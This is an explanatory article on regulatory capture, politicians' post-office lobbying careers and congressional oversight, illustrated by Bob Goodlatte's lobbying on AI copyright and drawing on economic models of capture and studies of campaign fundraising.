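# Regulatory capture, politicians' lobbying careers and the oversight of technology

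## What oversight, lobbying and regulatory capture are

Legislative oversight is a legislature's work of examining companies and government agencies and correcting them through laws, hearings, budgets and confirmations. Companies try to influence that work, and most of the ways they do so are lawful. They hire lobbyists and former officeholders, and their executives donate to election campaigns. Regulatory capture exists when an industry has steered the rules, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. Economists and political scientists have written about capture since at least the 1950s, mostly in the United States context. The rise of artificial intelligence has given them more to study. By February 2026, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026).

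### A committee chairman and his later clients

Bob Goodlatte, a Republican from Virginia, sat in the US House of Representatives for 26 years and chaired its Judiciary Committee from 2013 until he left in January 2019. The committee handles copyright law, which gave him power over publishers, film studios and the technology companies that use their works. In 2013 he began a review of that law, which included 20 hearings and about 100 witnesses over four years. One result was a 2017 bill to change how the register of copyrights, who runs the US Copyright Office and advises Congress, is chosen. The librarian of Congress had always picked the register. Under Goodlatte's bill, the president would pick one from a list drawn up by congressional leaders and the librarian, and the Senate would have to agree. The House passed the bill by 378 votes to 48 (IPWatchdog, 2017), but it stalled in the Senate.

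Goodlatte now has a lobbying firm, the Goodlatte Group. It represents the Association of American Publishers and the Walt Disney Company on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Both clients have a large stake in whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission, which the federal courts have yet to settle. In June 2026 the House passed another bill, H.R. 6028, that would let the president appoint the register. Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026) reports that Goodlatte had lobbied for Disney around this bill too. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) that his firm signed in July lists H.R. 6028 alongside AI, streaming and theme parks.

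Nothing in this sequence breaks the law, and the order of events does not show that money changed his mind. Years before Disney became his client, he already wanted the president to appoint the register. In April 2025 he appeared at a Washington forum on AI and copyright with Maria Pallante, who was register from 2011 to 2016 and now heads the publishers' association. According to Publishers Weekly's *Politicians Assert U.S. Constitution Mandates Protecting Creativity*, he argued there that AI has to rest on human creativity and that creators must be rewarded. The audience could not have known whether he spoke from conviction or as a paid advocate, and he may well have been doing both. He also does not work only for business. Soon after leaving Congress he registered as a lobbyist for the Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability, and his later filings with the U.S. Senate include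 bills to limit government surveillance.

### How a legislature oversees an industry

Congress can deal with a technology company directly or supervise the agency that enforces the law on that company. Passing a law is its strongest tool and usually its slowest. For example, copyright statutes predate generative AI, and as of November 2026 Congress had not updated them for it (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*).

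Hearings are quicker. A committee calls witnesses and questions them in public, as a Senate subcommittee did in July 2025, when the novelist David Baldacci and the attorney Maxwell Pritt testified about AI training. Pritt accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of piracy on a national scale. A hearing can change behaviour without changing any rule. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein found that agency infractions that led to a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not.

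If a company or agency refuses to cooperate, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. Anyone who defies it risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, although the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case. Congress also sets agencies' budgets and can attach a rider to a spending bill, such as one that forbids an agency to spend money enforcing a particular rule. The Senate confirms or rejects the president's nominees for many senior posts.

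Control over appointments can matter as much as the text of a law. For example, in May 2025 President Trump fired the librarian of Congress and then moved to fire the register of copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, whose office had just published a draft report that raised concerns about training AI on copyrighted material. She sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay in the post, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). Supporters of H.R. 6028 argue that a presidential appointee should lead the Copyright Office because much of its work is executive. A coalition of library, technology and public interest groups says this could politicise decisions about copyright and AI.

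Much oversight is less visible than this. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) concluded that Congress oversees the executive branch far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Individual members write letters to agency heads, file comments on draft rules and give speeches. *What Happens After the Alarm?* (Hall and Miler, 2008) treats such acts as signals. A long, detailed letter takes a member's office time to write, so the agency learns from it how hard that member is likely to fight.

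### Routine inspection and waiting for complaints

No legislature can watch everything its agencies do. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems on its own initiative, through staff who read agency documents, commission studies and hold regular hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress relies on citizens and interest groups to monitor agencies. It gives them access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court, and it steps in when somebody complains.

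The argument for fire alarms assumes that members of Congress want re-election, as Magazinnik (2020) explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. A patrol takes up members' time on matters no voter cares about. An alarm brings a member a problem that some constituent already cares about, and the member gets credit for fixing it, while the complainant has done the work of finding it. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress had chosen the less demanding kind of oversight rather than neglecting it. Later research qualifies this conclusion a little. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that committees also spend considerable resources monitoring agencies themselves.

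The weakness of fire-alarm oversight is that it depends on someone who knows about the harm and has the means to complain. AI makes the harm hard to discover. An author usually cannot find out whether a company trained a model on her books, as Senator Peter Welch of Vermont said at the forum where Goodlatte spoke. Welch's TRAIN Act would create a procedure for copyright owners to demand that information. It is a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, because Congress would leave the monitoring to copyright owners instead of doing it itself.

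The second condition favours organised interests. Hall and Miler interviewed lobbyists on both sides of a 1997 fight over stricter federal air quality standards. Lobbyists mostly approached legislators who already agreed with them, and supplied the facts and staff work those legislators needed to challenge or defend the agency. Sympathetic members who got more of this help intervened more. Environmental and health groups could use the method too, but business groups had an advantage that campaign contributions did not explain. The study covers one rulemaking at one agency, so it cannot settle how lobbying works in general, but it gives a reason to doubt that the loudest alarm comes from those who have suffered the most.

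### Lobbying, contributions and the revolving door

Lobbying is the attempt to influence officials' decisions, usually on someone else's behalf and often for pay. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires people who do enough paid lobbying to register as lobbyists and report every quarter. The reports cover the client, the issues and a rough figure for income, but not what the lobbyist asked for. The Goodlatte Group's July report, for example, lists "Artificial intelligence issues" without giving a position. Shadow lobbying is paid work to influence policy by people who do not register, often under titles such as adviser, so researchers' counts based on these reports miss it.

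Campaign contributions are gifts of money to a candidate or party for an election. Politicians receive them while still in office, whereas a lobbying salary comes afterwards. In early 2014, while Goodlatte was chairman, a fundraising committee in his name took in more than $143,000 from technology companies' political committees, executives and lobbyists. Nearly all of it arrived in the 19 days after he held a hearing on internet sales tax, according to Roll Call's *Chairman Goodlatte Receives $143,000 While Considering Legislation*. The committee's largest transfer, $72,506, went to the Republican Party's campaign arm for House elections, and only $39,243 went to his own campaign. He had also raised money from both sides of the copyright dispute. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera* (2012) lists $67,819 from the computer and internet industry and $56,500 from television, film and music for the 2010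 election. Goodlatte took a good deal of money from Silicon Valley but ended up representing the companies that want AI developers to pay, so donations are a poor guide to whom a politician will later work for.

The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and jobs in the industries that public office affects. Goodlatte and Pallante both left public office for such jobs. Congressional staff do the same, in larger numbers than the well-known cases suggest. Stewart Jeffries advised Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee on antitrust for seven years, later worked for Google, and now runs a lobbying firm whose clients include Google, Amazon and Meta. Elizabeth Frazee, once an aide to Goodlatte, founded a firm that represents X, formerly Twitter. Former House members must wait a year before they may lobby their old colleagues, but this cooling-off period delays the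 move without preventing it.

People also move from industry into government. Campaign Legal Center's *Former Lobbyists Now Have Unlimited Access to Lead the Agencies They Lobbied* (2026) counts at least 47 former lobbyists who held senior executive posts or were nominees for them in April 2026. One of them, Kyle Kunkler, worked for the American Soybean Association and lobbied the Environmental Protection Agency in spring 2025 to allow the weedkiller dicamba again. Within weeks of leaving the association, he held a senior pesticide post in the EPA office he had lobbied. By early 2026 the agency had approved dicamba for use on genetically engineered cotton and soybeans.

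### What separates capture from bribery and from ordinary influence

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known statement of capture in 1971, when he argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and shape it for their benefit. Under the definition of capture, someone who alleges it has to show that a rule or its enforcement moved away from the public interest, that it moved towards the industry, and that the industry's efforts caused the change. Kunkler's case looks bad, but it meets the third requirement only if the EPA would have decided otherwise without him. An administration that wanted looser pesticide rules might have approved dicamba whoever held the job.

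Bribery is narrower than regulatory capture. An official agrees to take something of value in return for an official act, and both sides commit a crime. Capture requires no such agreement, because officials who rely on an industry for information, or who have spent their careers working with its people, can come to favour it sincerely. Bribery can also occur without capture, since a bribe may buy one permit and leave the rules unchanged.

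The line between capture and ordinary influence is much harder to draw. Companies often know things that lawmakers need to know, and a lobbyist who prevents a badly drafted rule has done the public a service. The publishing, film, music and software industries supported Goodlatte's 2017 bill, but so did the main federation of trade unions, and the Judiciary Committee approved it by 27 votes to 1. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California opposed it on the House floor, warning of its potential for "empowering special interests", according to the Congressional Record's *Register of Copyrights Selection and Accountability Act of 2017* (2017). Whether the bill was good policy that industry supported or a policy designed to serve industry depends on what one thinks the public interest in copyright is, and people who have studied the question disagree.

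In technology policy, industries often want opposite things. Publishers and studios want tighter limits on AI training, and AI developers want looser ones, so a former chairman who lobbies for publishers may push Congress towards stricter oversight of AI. The risk of capture is also an argument against making new rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape any statute written specially for them, and would rather leave AI to general law and the courts. That is a serious objection to some AI bills, but an industry can also gain from having no rules, so inaction does not prove that lawmakers have stayed independent.

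### From candidacy to oversight

Private money can affect oversight at several points in a political career, starting with the first campaign. Running for office costs money and often months of income, which may decide who gets to be an overseer. Winners have to keep raising money, some of it for their party, whose leaders influence which committees they sit on. When they leave, lobbying firms may offer them far more than they earned in office. The prospect of that pay may draw some people into politics, tempt others to leave early, and change how officials vote and question witnesses while they are in office. All of this affects oversight only if the work suffers, for example because committees ask worse questions or agencies enforce less.

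One of these links can hold while another fails. If lobbying firms mostly hire politicians for views they have always held, as Disney may have done with Goodlatte, many politicians would become lobbyists without the prospect of those jobs changing anyone's votes. If officials instead adjust their conduct to please future employers, the damage happens years before they register as lobbyists, and a ban on lobbying after office would work mainly by reducing the reward they expect.

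### How to read the studies' numbers

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, and a per cent change is that difference relative to the starting percentage. If the share of retiring legislators who become lobbyists rises from 10% to 15%, it has risen by 5 percentage points, or 50 per cent. Press reports tend to use the larger figure. The wording matters for Feinstein's result on hearings. Suppose that 60 of every 100 infractions recurred without a hearing. If hearings cut that by 18.5 per cent, about 49 would recur; if they cut it by 18.5 percentage points, between 41 and 42 would. The gap between the two measures is especially large when the starting share is tiny, since a rise from 1% to 2% is one percentage point but 100 per cent.

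Cause is harder to establish. Legislators who later lobby for an industry may have voted with it more often than their colleagues did. The prospect of a job could explain this correlation, but it is equally consistent with firms hiring people who already agreed with them. Collecting more cases of the same kind will not distinguish between the two explanations.

A difference-in-differences comparison does better, because it uses a change in the rules that reached some places and not others. Imagine that some states adopt a two-year cooling-off period. In those states the share of departing legislators who become lobbyists falls from 12% to 7%, a drop of 5 points. In states with no new rule it falls from 10% to 8% over the same years, a drop of 2 points that the rule cannot have caused. Subtracting one change from the other gives the estimate:

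(7 − 12) − (8 − 10) = −3 percentage points

Without the rule, the first group's share would presumably have fallen from 12% to 10%, so the rule cut it by 3 points, or 30% of what it would otherwise have been. Lasting differences between the states, such as richer industries or longer sessions, do not affect the result because each state is compared with its own past.

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if no state had changed its rules. Researchers can check whether they did so in the years before the change, but that does not guarantee that they would have continued to. The assumption is most doubtful when a state acts in response to a scandal. The scandal might have put legislators off lobbying jobs, or firms off hiring them, even without a new law, and researchers would then mistake the scandal's effect for the law's.

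## How an industry can capture its overseers

Most theories of capture start from a difference in how much each person or firm stands to gain or lose. Suppose a safety rule would cost one firm $100 million and be worth $4 to each of 50 million people. The public's gain is $200 million, twice the firm's loss. But few people will spend an evening studying a rule over $4, while the firm has a strong reason to fight it. Spending $2 million on lobbyists is worthwhile for the firm if it raises the chance of blocking the rule by more than two percentage points.

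The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the 50 million do not pool their money and outspend the firm. Everyone would benefit from the rule, including people who gave nothing towards winning it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake find it easier to organise, and a single firm does not have to.

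Scattered interests still win quite often, even though Olson's reasoning implies that concentrated interests have the easier task. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, points to the repeated successes of scattered interests in environmental, consumer and tax policy, and argues that solid evidence of capture by concentrated interests is hard to find.

### Regulation as something an industry buys

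Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, used Olson's reasoning to treat regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. An industry may want cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes for its products, or help with fixing prices. Cash is often less attractive than it looks, because new firms will enter the industry to share it. Stigler argued that oil refiners preferred import quotas for this reason. He estimated that the quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

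Politicians need votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. It can donate, raise funds or employ party workers. If a legislator turned down ten large industries, all ten would work to elect someone more obliging. Stigler also guessed that legislators are paid partly through their private businesses. He thought this was why so many of them are lawyers, since a company can hire a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

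Stigler had only modest evidence for this. His main test concerned the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. States with long rail hauls, where trucks were less of a threat to trains, allowed heavier trucks, and Stigler read this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* gives another possible reason. States with long rail hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people. Stigler's thesis also fits badly with the deregulation of US airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which removed many of the barriers to competition that he expected industries to defend.

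Sam Peltzman, another economist, revised the theory in 1976. In his version, regulators seek as much political support as they can get from everyone affected, including consumers. Raising a regulated price gains them support from producers but loses them support from customers, so they stop when a further rise would lose as much support as it gained. An industry therefore usually benefits, but less than it would choose for itself. The gains are also uneven within the industry. "Every identifiable group contains winners and losers," Peltzman wrote, as quoted in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*. Stigler's oil figures had already suggested this, since the quotas let the smallest refiners import 11.4% of their daily oil consumption and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more weight in politics than in the market.

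### Weighing contributions against public welfare

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, gave this balancing act a simple mathematical form. They wanted to explain why governments protect some industries from imports, but the reasoning applies to other policies too. A politician tries to make this sum as large as possible:

G = C + aW

C is total campaign contributions, and W is the welfare of the whole public, including the firm's owners. The weight a is the number of dollars in contributions the politician would give up for one more dollar of public welfare.

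Blocking the safety rule saves the firm $100 million and costs everyone else $200 million, a net loss of $100 million. If the politician gives that loss a weight, a, of 0.05, it counts as $5 million (0.05 × $100 million), and any contribution above that blocks the rule. The firm would have paid up to $100 million, so it can block the rule for a small fraction of its limit.

That result depends heavily on the value of a, and 0.05 is only an illustration. Blocking this rule is worth the money to the firm only if a is below 1. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, an empirical paper that shares the earlier one's title, used American trade protection in 1983 to estimate that a was between 50 and 88. The firm would then have to offer at least $5 billion, 50 times what the rule would cost it. Dutoit, Grether and Olarreaga found that the Indian government gave contributions a third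 of the weight it gave welfare, which makes a equal to 3 and means the firm would have to offer $300 million. The rule would survive under either estimate.

If these estimates are right, contributions mainly decide close cases. If the rule were worth $2.02 to each person instead of $4, blocking it would cost the public only $1 million on balance. On the American figures, a contribution of between $50 million and $88 million would then be enough to get it blocked, and the firm would still profit.

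The estimates themselves may be a poor guide to how much politicians care about money. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated a simpler world in which a government restricts imports whenever they surge, but only for organised industries. When they ran the standard test on this artificial data, the results looked just like support for Grossman and Helpman's model.

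### Overseers who know less than the firm

In Grossman and Helpman's model, the politician knows what each policy is worth to the public. Real overseers often have to learn this from the industry, or from an agency that deals with it. Laffont and Tirole studied the consequences of this dependence in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published as a journal article in 1991).

The model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes discovers the truth, and can then either prove it to Congress or pretend to have found nothing. The agency cannot invent evidence. Congress sees only what the firm spends and what the agency reports.

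A project might cost an efficient firm $80 million and an inefficient one $100 million. If Congress cannot tell which kind it is dealing with, it may have to pay $100 million to get the work done, and an efficient firm keeps the extra $20 million. The agency's silence about the firm's costs is therefore worth $20 million to an efficient firm. Favours are a wasteful way to reward silence, because they carry legal risk and an official would often prefer money. If the firm must spend $2 to give an official $1 worth of benefit, it can offer at most $10 million worth.

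In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress can promise the agency at least as much for evidence as the firm would offer for silence. It can also reduce what the firm gains from silence by tying payment more closely to the firm's actual spending, but a firm that keeps less of any saving has less reason to save. The threat of capture therefore costs the public money even if no official ever takes a favour, because Congress has accepted a less efficient contract to remove the temptation. Laffont and Tirole also conclude that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress uninformed, because concealment is the only thing an official in the model can sell.

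They assume that Congress itself serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. They suggest that the "agency" could also stand for a regulator together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" for all the other members. That version is closer to the subject here because it includes the committee's members among the people an industry might win over.

Engstrom gives a real example of how little Congress may know. Under the False Claims Act, private citizens can sue companies that defraud the government, and the Justice Department chooses which suits to join. In 2011 there were more than 600 such suits, which recovered $3 billion. Until Engstrom built a large dataset, even the department's overseers in Congress had no overall view of its choices. He thinks people should worry more about capture in individual decisions like these, including decisions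 not to enforce a law, than in rulemaking, where agencies must give notice and let outsiders take part.

An industry can also influence officials without offering them anything. Wei, Ezell and colleagues distinguish two ways in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In information capture, companies shape what officials know, for example by setting the agenda, controlling the release of facts or overwhelming an agency with documents. In cultural capture, officials and industry share a background, friends or a sense of who counts as an expert, so the industry's assumptions seem like common sense. People who blame bank regulators for the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 often describe cultural capture, arguing that the regulators sincerely came to believe that what was good for Wall Street was good for the country.

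Engstrom doubts that this kind of capture differs from ordinary persuasion, in which some ideas win and others lose. His objection is strong against cultural capture, since almost any belief can look captured to someone who disagrees with it. It is weaker against information capture. If a company withheld test results that would have changed an official's mind, an investigator can find the results and show that the official never saw them.

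### Three ways a future job can matter

Laffont and Tirole list later employment among the ways interest groups influence officials, and describe it as more common than bribery. Economists and political scientists have since proposed quite different ideas about what effect these jobs have.

One form of capture is a bargain in which an official goes easy on a company and the company later hires him. Under such a bargain, we would expect him to be lenient towards that company in particular, put little effort into investigating it and, if he is a legislator, vote the way it wants.

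Another mechanism is display, in which officials who hope to leave try to look valuable to many possible employers. How they behave depends on what those employers want. A law firm that defends companies against an agency wants people who know how to build a case, so an ambitious official can impress it by being thorough and tough. A legislator might prefer to display sympathy. *Voting for a Career* (Egerod, 2017) describes senators who present themselves as champions of an industry in the hope that someone in it will hire them. Their votes should drift towards the industry's average position rather than that of one company.

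The last possibility is that the employer is paying for access, through the official's contacts and knowledge of how an office works. These become useful to the employer only once the official has left, so the prospect of the job does not change how the official behaves in office.

| Account | Strictness in office | Effort in office | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain | Softer on the company that later hires | Lower where that company is concerned | Towards that company's position |
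| Display | Tougher if employers want skill, softer if they want sympathy | Higher | Towards the industry's general position if the legislator is showing sympathy |
| Access | No change | No change | No change |

These predictions overlap more than the table suggests. An official who is soft on a whole industry will also be soft on the company that eventually hires him, so a researcher has to compare how he treated that company with how he treated its rivals. Leaving office can also change behaviour by itself. A senator who will never face the voters again may vote more as she pleases, and Egerod expects such people to become more partisan. A fair test therefore compares officials who left for such jobs with colleagues who left but did not take them. It can also use legislators who lost an election. They had less chance to plan a second career, so any change caused by anticipating a future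 job should be weaker among them.

Researchers have found some support for each account. De Chiara and Schwarz, whose model is described below, cite evidence that patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them, and that tougher enforcement by government lawyers was weakly associated with later jobs at law firms. Egerod's results for the Senate fit the display account better than the account of bargains with single companies.

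### Why an employer would keep an unspoken promise

The weakness of the bargain account is that the company can withhold the promised job once it has the vote it wanted. The official cannot sue over an unwritten promise, and may have committed a crime if the promise was written down. A careful official would foresee this and refuse to be lenient.

The usual explanation for why a firm keeps rewarding lenient officials with jobs is that it deals with officials again and again. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a long-lived firm that meets a series of short-serving officials, each of whom may find evidence that its product is unsafe. Suppose leniency is worth $10 million a year to the firm, and each year it hires one former official at a cost of $1 million more than he is worth as an employee. If it turned one away, it would save $1 million once. But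 the officials still in post would see that leniency is not rewarded and stop being lenient, and the firm would lose $9 million in every later year. A patient firm will therefore keep hiring former officials.

Hiring former officials can influence current ones because it is public. People inside the agency can see which colleagues got good jobs, so nobody needs to propose a deal. A bribe has to stay secret, so it can't show the next official that the firm rewards help. The firm can also always say that it hired the former official for his expertise. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that the usual measures against corruption, such as whistleblower protection, therefore do little against this kind of capture.

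By the same reasoning, unspoken promises should fail when a firm expects to deal with the agency only once or cares little about later years, because it then has little or nothing to lose by breaking its word. A start-up that needs one bill passed and may not exist in three years can make such promises less credibly than a lobbying firm that recruits from every Congress.

Legislators are a slightly different case, because a law usually helps a whole industry while only one company pays the former senator's salary. The other companies benefit for free, which is Olson's problem again, now within an industry. Egerod's answer is that the hire also gives the employer contacts and political information that the other companies don't get. Companies can easily check which legislators supported them, since votes are public and organisations such as the US Chamber of Commerce publish scorecards of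 them.

Access and bargains can therefore support each other. A company that hires former members of Congress only for their contacts still gives sitting members a reason to stay on good terms with it, whether or not it intends to.

### How to show that capture has happened

All these theories explain how capture could come about, but a case that fits one of them is not necessarily capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars treat such cases as proven capture. Their oldest example is a letter of 1892, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, predicting that the older it got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that a lawyer with an interest in the matter expected the commission to side with the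 railways, but historians and senators have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

Many researchers now use Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Under this definition, a shift from the public interest to the industry's counts as capture only if it happens "consistently or repeatedly" and "by the intent and action of the industry itself", as quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. One bad decision is therefore not enough, and neither is a shift that the industry caused unintentionally.

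In 2011 Meredith Attwell Baker, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, left to become a vice-president of Comcast, which the commission regulated. Her vote had been pivotal in a series of decisions that favoured the industry. To show capture, an investigator would first have to say what decisions in the public interest would have looked like, then show that the commission kept departing from them in the industry's favour, and finally show that it did so because of something the industry had done. Baker's new job is evidence only for the last point, and weak evidence, because an outsider could not tell whether Comcast was repaying a favour, rewarding ability or buying contacts.

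The requirement of intent is awkward to apply to future jobs in general. If members of Congress soften their votes because they have noticed who gets hired, and the companies were only looking for good lobbyists, then money has shifted policy without any company intending it. I expect few cases to be clear enough to show whether the companies intended to influence policy.

Defining the public interest is harder still. Carpenter has suggested in the online magazine ProMarket that it could be defined by the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. An agency is then captured when special interests have steered it away from what the law intended. This test is reasonable for agencies but much less useful for legislators, since they write the laws and an industry may have influenced the writing. Engstrom sees no reason to think that congressional subcommittees are harder to influence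 than agencies, although people who distrust agencies often want Congress to decide more itself. He notes how often members from Iowa sit on the agriculture committees.

The industry may also be right. Suppose the firm in the first example tells lawmakers that the safety rule is worth only $1 to each person, and they block it. If the true figure is $4, the public has lost $100 million on balance. If the firm's figure is correct, the benefits come to $50 million against a cost of $100 million, and blocking the rule has saved the public $50 million. The lobbying and the vote are identical in the two cases, but only the first could be capture. Wei and colleagues do not count industry influence as capture when the resulting policy benefits the public. Carrigan and Coglianese similarly criticise Stigler for assuming that what helps an industry must hurt everyone else. Licensing a profession, for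 example, may keep out competitors and also protect customers from incompetence.

The degree of capture also matters because it affects the remedy. Engstrom and others call capture strong when regulation does so much harm that the public would be better off without it. Under weak capture, the rules are worse than they should be but still better than none. Abolishing an agency makes sense only when capture is strong, and Engstrom is sceptical of most proposals that assume it is.

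For legislators, then, it is easier to show that a prospective employer influenced a vote than that the vote harmed the public. Egerod thinks this influence might even be welcome in a polarised Congress, because most American interest groups are closer to the political centre than most senators are, so a senator who courts a future employer will probably become more moderate. Voters who elected the senator for her less moderate views could reasonably disagree.

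## How campaign money affects who gets elected

Theories of capture focus on how an industry might win over people already in office. Money also matters earlier, in elections, starting months before anyone votes. An American who wants a seat in Congress usually has to live without a salary while campaigning, raise initial funds from people she knows, and convince party leaders that she can raise more. Then she has to win a primary, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. Some people drop out at each step, and many never start.

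### Lost wages and the first donations

Adam Bonica (2016), in *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success*, compares running for Congress today with going to university a hundred years ago, when few people could afford to give up the wages. Carnes and Lupu (2026), in *How to Elect More Working-Class Americans and Why It Matters*, report that people in working-class jobs are more likely than others to say they can't run because they can't give up their income or their job, but that they dread fundraising about as much as professionals do.

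Candidates who can spare the time to run then need money for staff and leaflets. EMILY's List, which funds Democratic women who support abortion rights, tells candidates in its fundraising manual to start with family, friends and close colleagues, who will give out of loyalty whatever the polls show. Their donations pay the first bills and persuade strangers that the campaign is serious.

Bonica measured how much this first round depends on a candidate's profession. He collected data on the education and careers of all 5,005 people who ran for Congress in the elections from 2010 to 2014, and added up what non-incumbent House candidates raised from individuals in their first 90 days. Lawyers averaged $96,098 and everyone else $44,012. Graduates of elite law schools averaged $145,726, and candidates without a four-year degree $27,862. The pattern held when he left out people who had held elected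 office before, and when he looked at the first 30 or 180 days instead.

Lawyers do well in elections partly because other lawyers donate to their campaigns. About 70% of Harvard and Yale law graduates are political donors. Lawyers make up 0.4% of American adults but held 39% of House seats and 56% of Senate seats in the 2017–2019 Congress, according to *Why Are There So Many Lawyers in Congress?* (Bonica, 2020). Lawyers who run win at twice the rate of other candidates. Voters don't especially like lawyers, and in an experiment Bonica cites, survey respondents marked candidates down for a legal background. Lawyers hold only 13% of seats in the British Parliament, and between 2% and 6% in France, Sweden and Japan. The United States has more lawyers per head than most countries, but Congress has over twice as many as that would predict. This is consistent with fundraising as the explanation,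 though these countries differ in many other ways.

Party officials watch how much candidates raise early on. In 2006 Rahm Emanuel ran the Democratic committee for House elections, and his staff judged candidates almost entirely by how much they had raised. The committee gave good fundraisers advertising and advice and shut out the rest. UC Irvine's *The Money Signal* (2026) describes a book by the political scientist Danielle Thomsen, who used more than 40 years of data to show that early fundraising also brings attention from other donors and the press. Candidates who fall behind may drop out before the vote. Walt Rogers, an Iowa state legislator, raised nearly $150,000 for a House race in 2014 but still dropped out before the primary, citing the money and the time it took to raise it.

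By Bonica's estimate, between 80% and 90% of recent congressional races were either uncontested or took place in districts that strongly favoured one party. In those districts, the primary effectively decides who wins the seat. He found that the candidate who raised the most money won 79% of contested primaries, while predictions based on previous office, education and occupation were right only 58% of the time. The 79% figure overstates the effect of money, because many donors give to the candidate they already expect to win.

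The candidate's own circle may also matter less than it did in the years Bonica studied. According to *No Experience Required*, political newcomers in the elections from 2016 to 2020 were more likely to win primaries if they had raised more early money from outside their district. Before that, the best predictor had been early money from inside the district. Newcomers without rich friends can now get started, though often with money from people who can't vote for them.

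### Why working-class people rarely run

About half of American jobs are working-class jobs, which Carnes and Lupu define as manual, service, clerical and informal work. People from those jobs made up 1% of the candidates in House primaries from 2008 to 2016. They held under 2% of state legislative seats in 2023, about 1% among Republicans and 2% among Democrats, according to Duke University's *Less Than 2 Percent Of State Legislators Are From The Working Class* (2024). Working-class candidates win over about as many voters as other candidates do, so voters are not the obstacle.

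Party recruiters may be part of the reason so few workers run. *Keeping Workers Off the Ballot* (Carnes, 2016) uses a 2013 survey sent to 6,219 county party leaders, of whom 1,118 replied. Two thirds of those who replied thought workers were worse at raising money than professionals. Each leader was also asked to choose between two invented candidates. A computer picked each candidate's job, sex, politics and skills at random, so if leaders avoided factory workers and receptionists, the job itself had to be the reason.

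A working-class job made leaders 6 percentage points less likely to encourage the candidate, though this estimate is barely statistically significant. It also made them 21 points less likely to expect the candidate to raise enough money, even when the profile listed fundraising experience for a local charity. The job made no clear difference to whether they expected the candidate to find volunteers, stay loyal to the party or be effective in office.

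Carnes knew of no study that tested whether workers raise less money. Bonica's figures lend some support to party leaders' view that they do. In their first 90 days, candidates without a four-year degree raised less than a third as much as lawyers, although a degree is only a rough stand-in for a job. Carnes roughly estimated that party leaders' choices explain about an eighth of the gap between workers' share of the population and their share of offices.

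The cost of campaigns may not explain the rest of the shortage of workers in office. No Congress in American history has drawn more than 2% or 3% of its members from working-class jobs, even when campaigns were cheap. Workers are also scarce in the legislatures of countries where campaigns are still cheap. Carnes and Lupu add that public funding for candidates in some US states does not seem to have brought more workers into office. They think the problem is that workers can't stop earning for months, and that the people who might help them run prefer candidates who can. They would let campaign funds cover more of a candidate's living expenses.

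### Moderates who stay out

Money is a smaller part of the reason few moderates run for Congress. In *Ideological Moderates Won't Run* (2014), Thomsen studied state legislators, because about half the members of Congress come from state legislatures. In a 1998 survey, 569 state legislators rated their chances of winning a primary for Congress. Republicans' estimates fell by 4 percentage points with each step towards the liberal end of the survey's ideological scale. Thomsen also compared the state legislators who ran for Congress between 2000 and 2010 with those who did not, using left-right scores estimated from campaign contributions.

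Moderate state legislators in both parties ran for Congress less often. The gap was widest among Republicans. A legislator as conservative as Paul Ryan, later Speaker of the House, was more than nine times as likely to run as one as moderate as former senator Olympia Snowe. Most state legislators never run for Congress, as Good Authority points out, so the gap is much less dramatic in percentage points. Thomsen argues that moderates run less because they expect to lose the primary, and to have little influence in Congress if they win.

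*Want to reduce polarization in Congress?*, a policy brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, links the shortage of moderates to the rising cost of running and the falling appeal of the job. It reports that more moderates ran in states that raised legislators' pay. Carnes and Lupu found that higher pay did not bring in more workers. Both findings can be true, since higher pay could make the job worthwhile for a moderate lawyer who can afford to campaign, while a warehouse worker may not be able to afford a campaign at all. The salaries that former members can earn as lobbyists may also affect the lawyer's decision.

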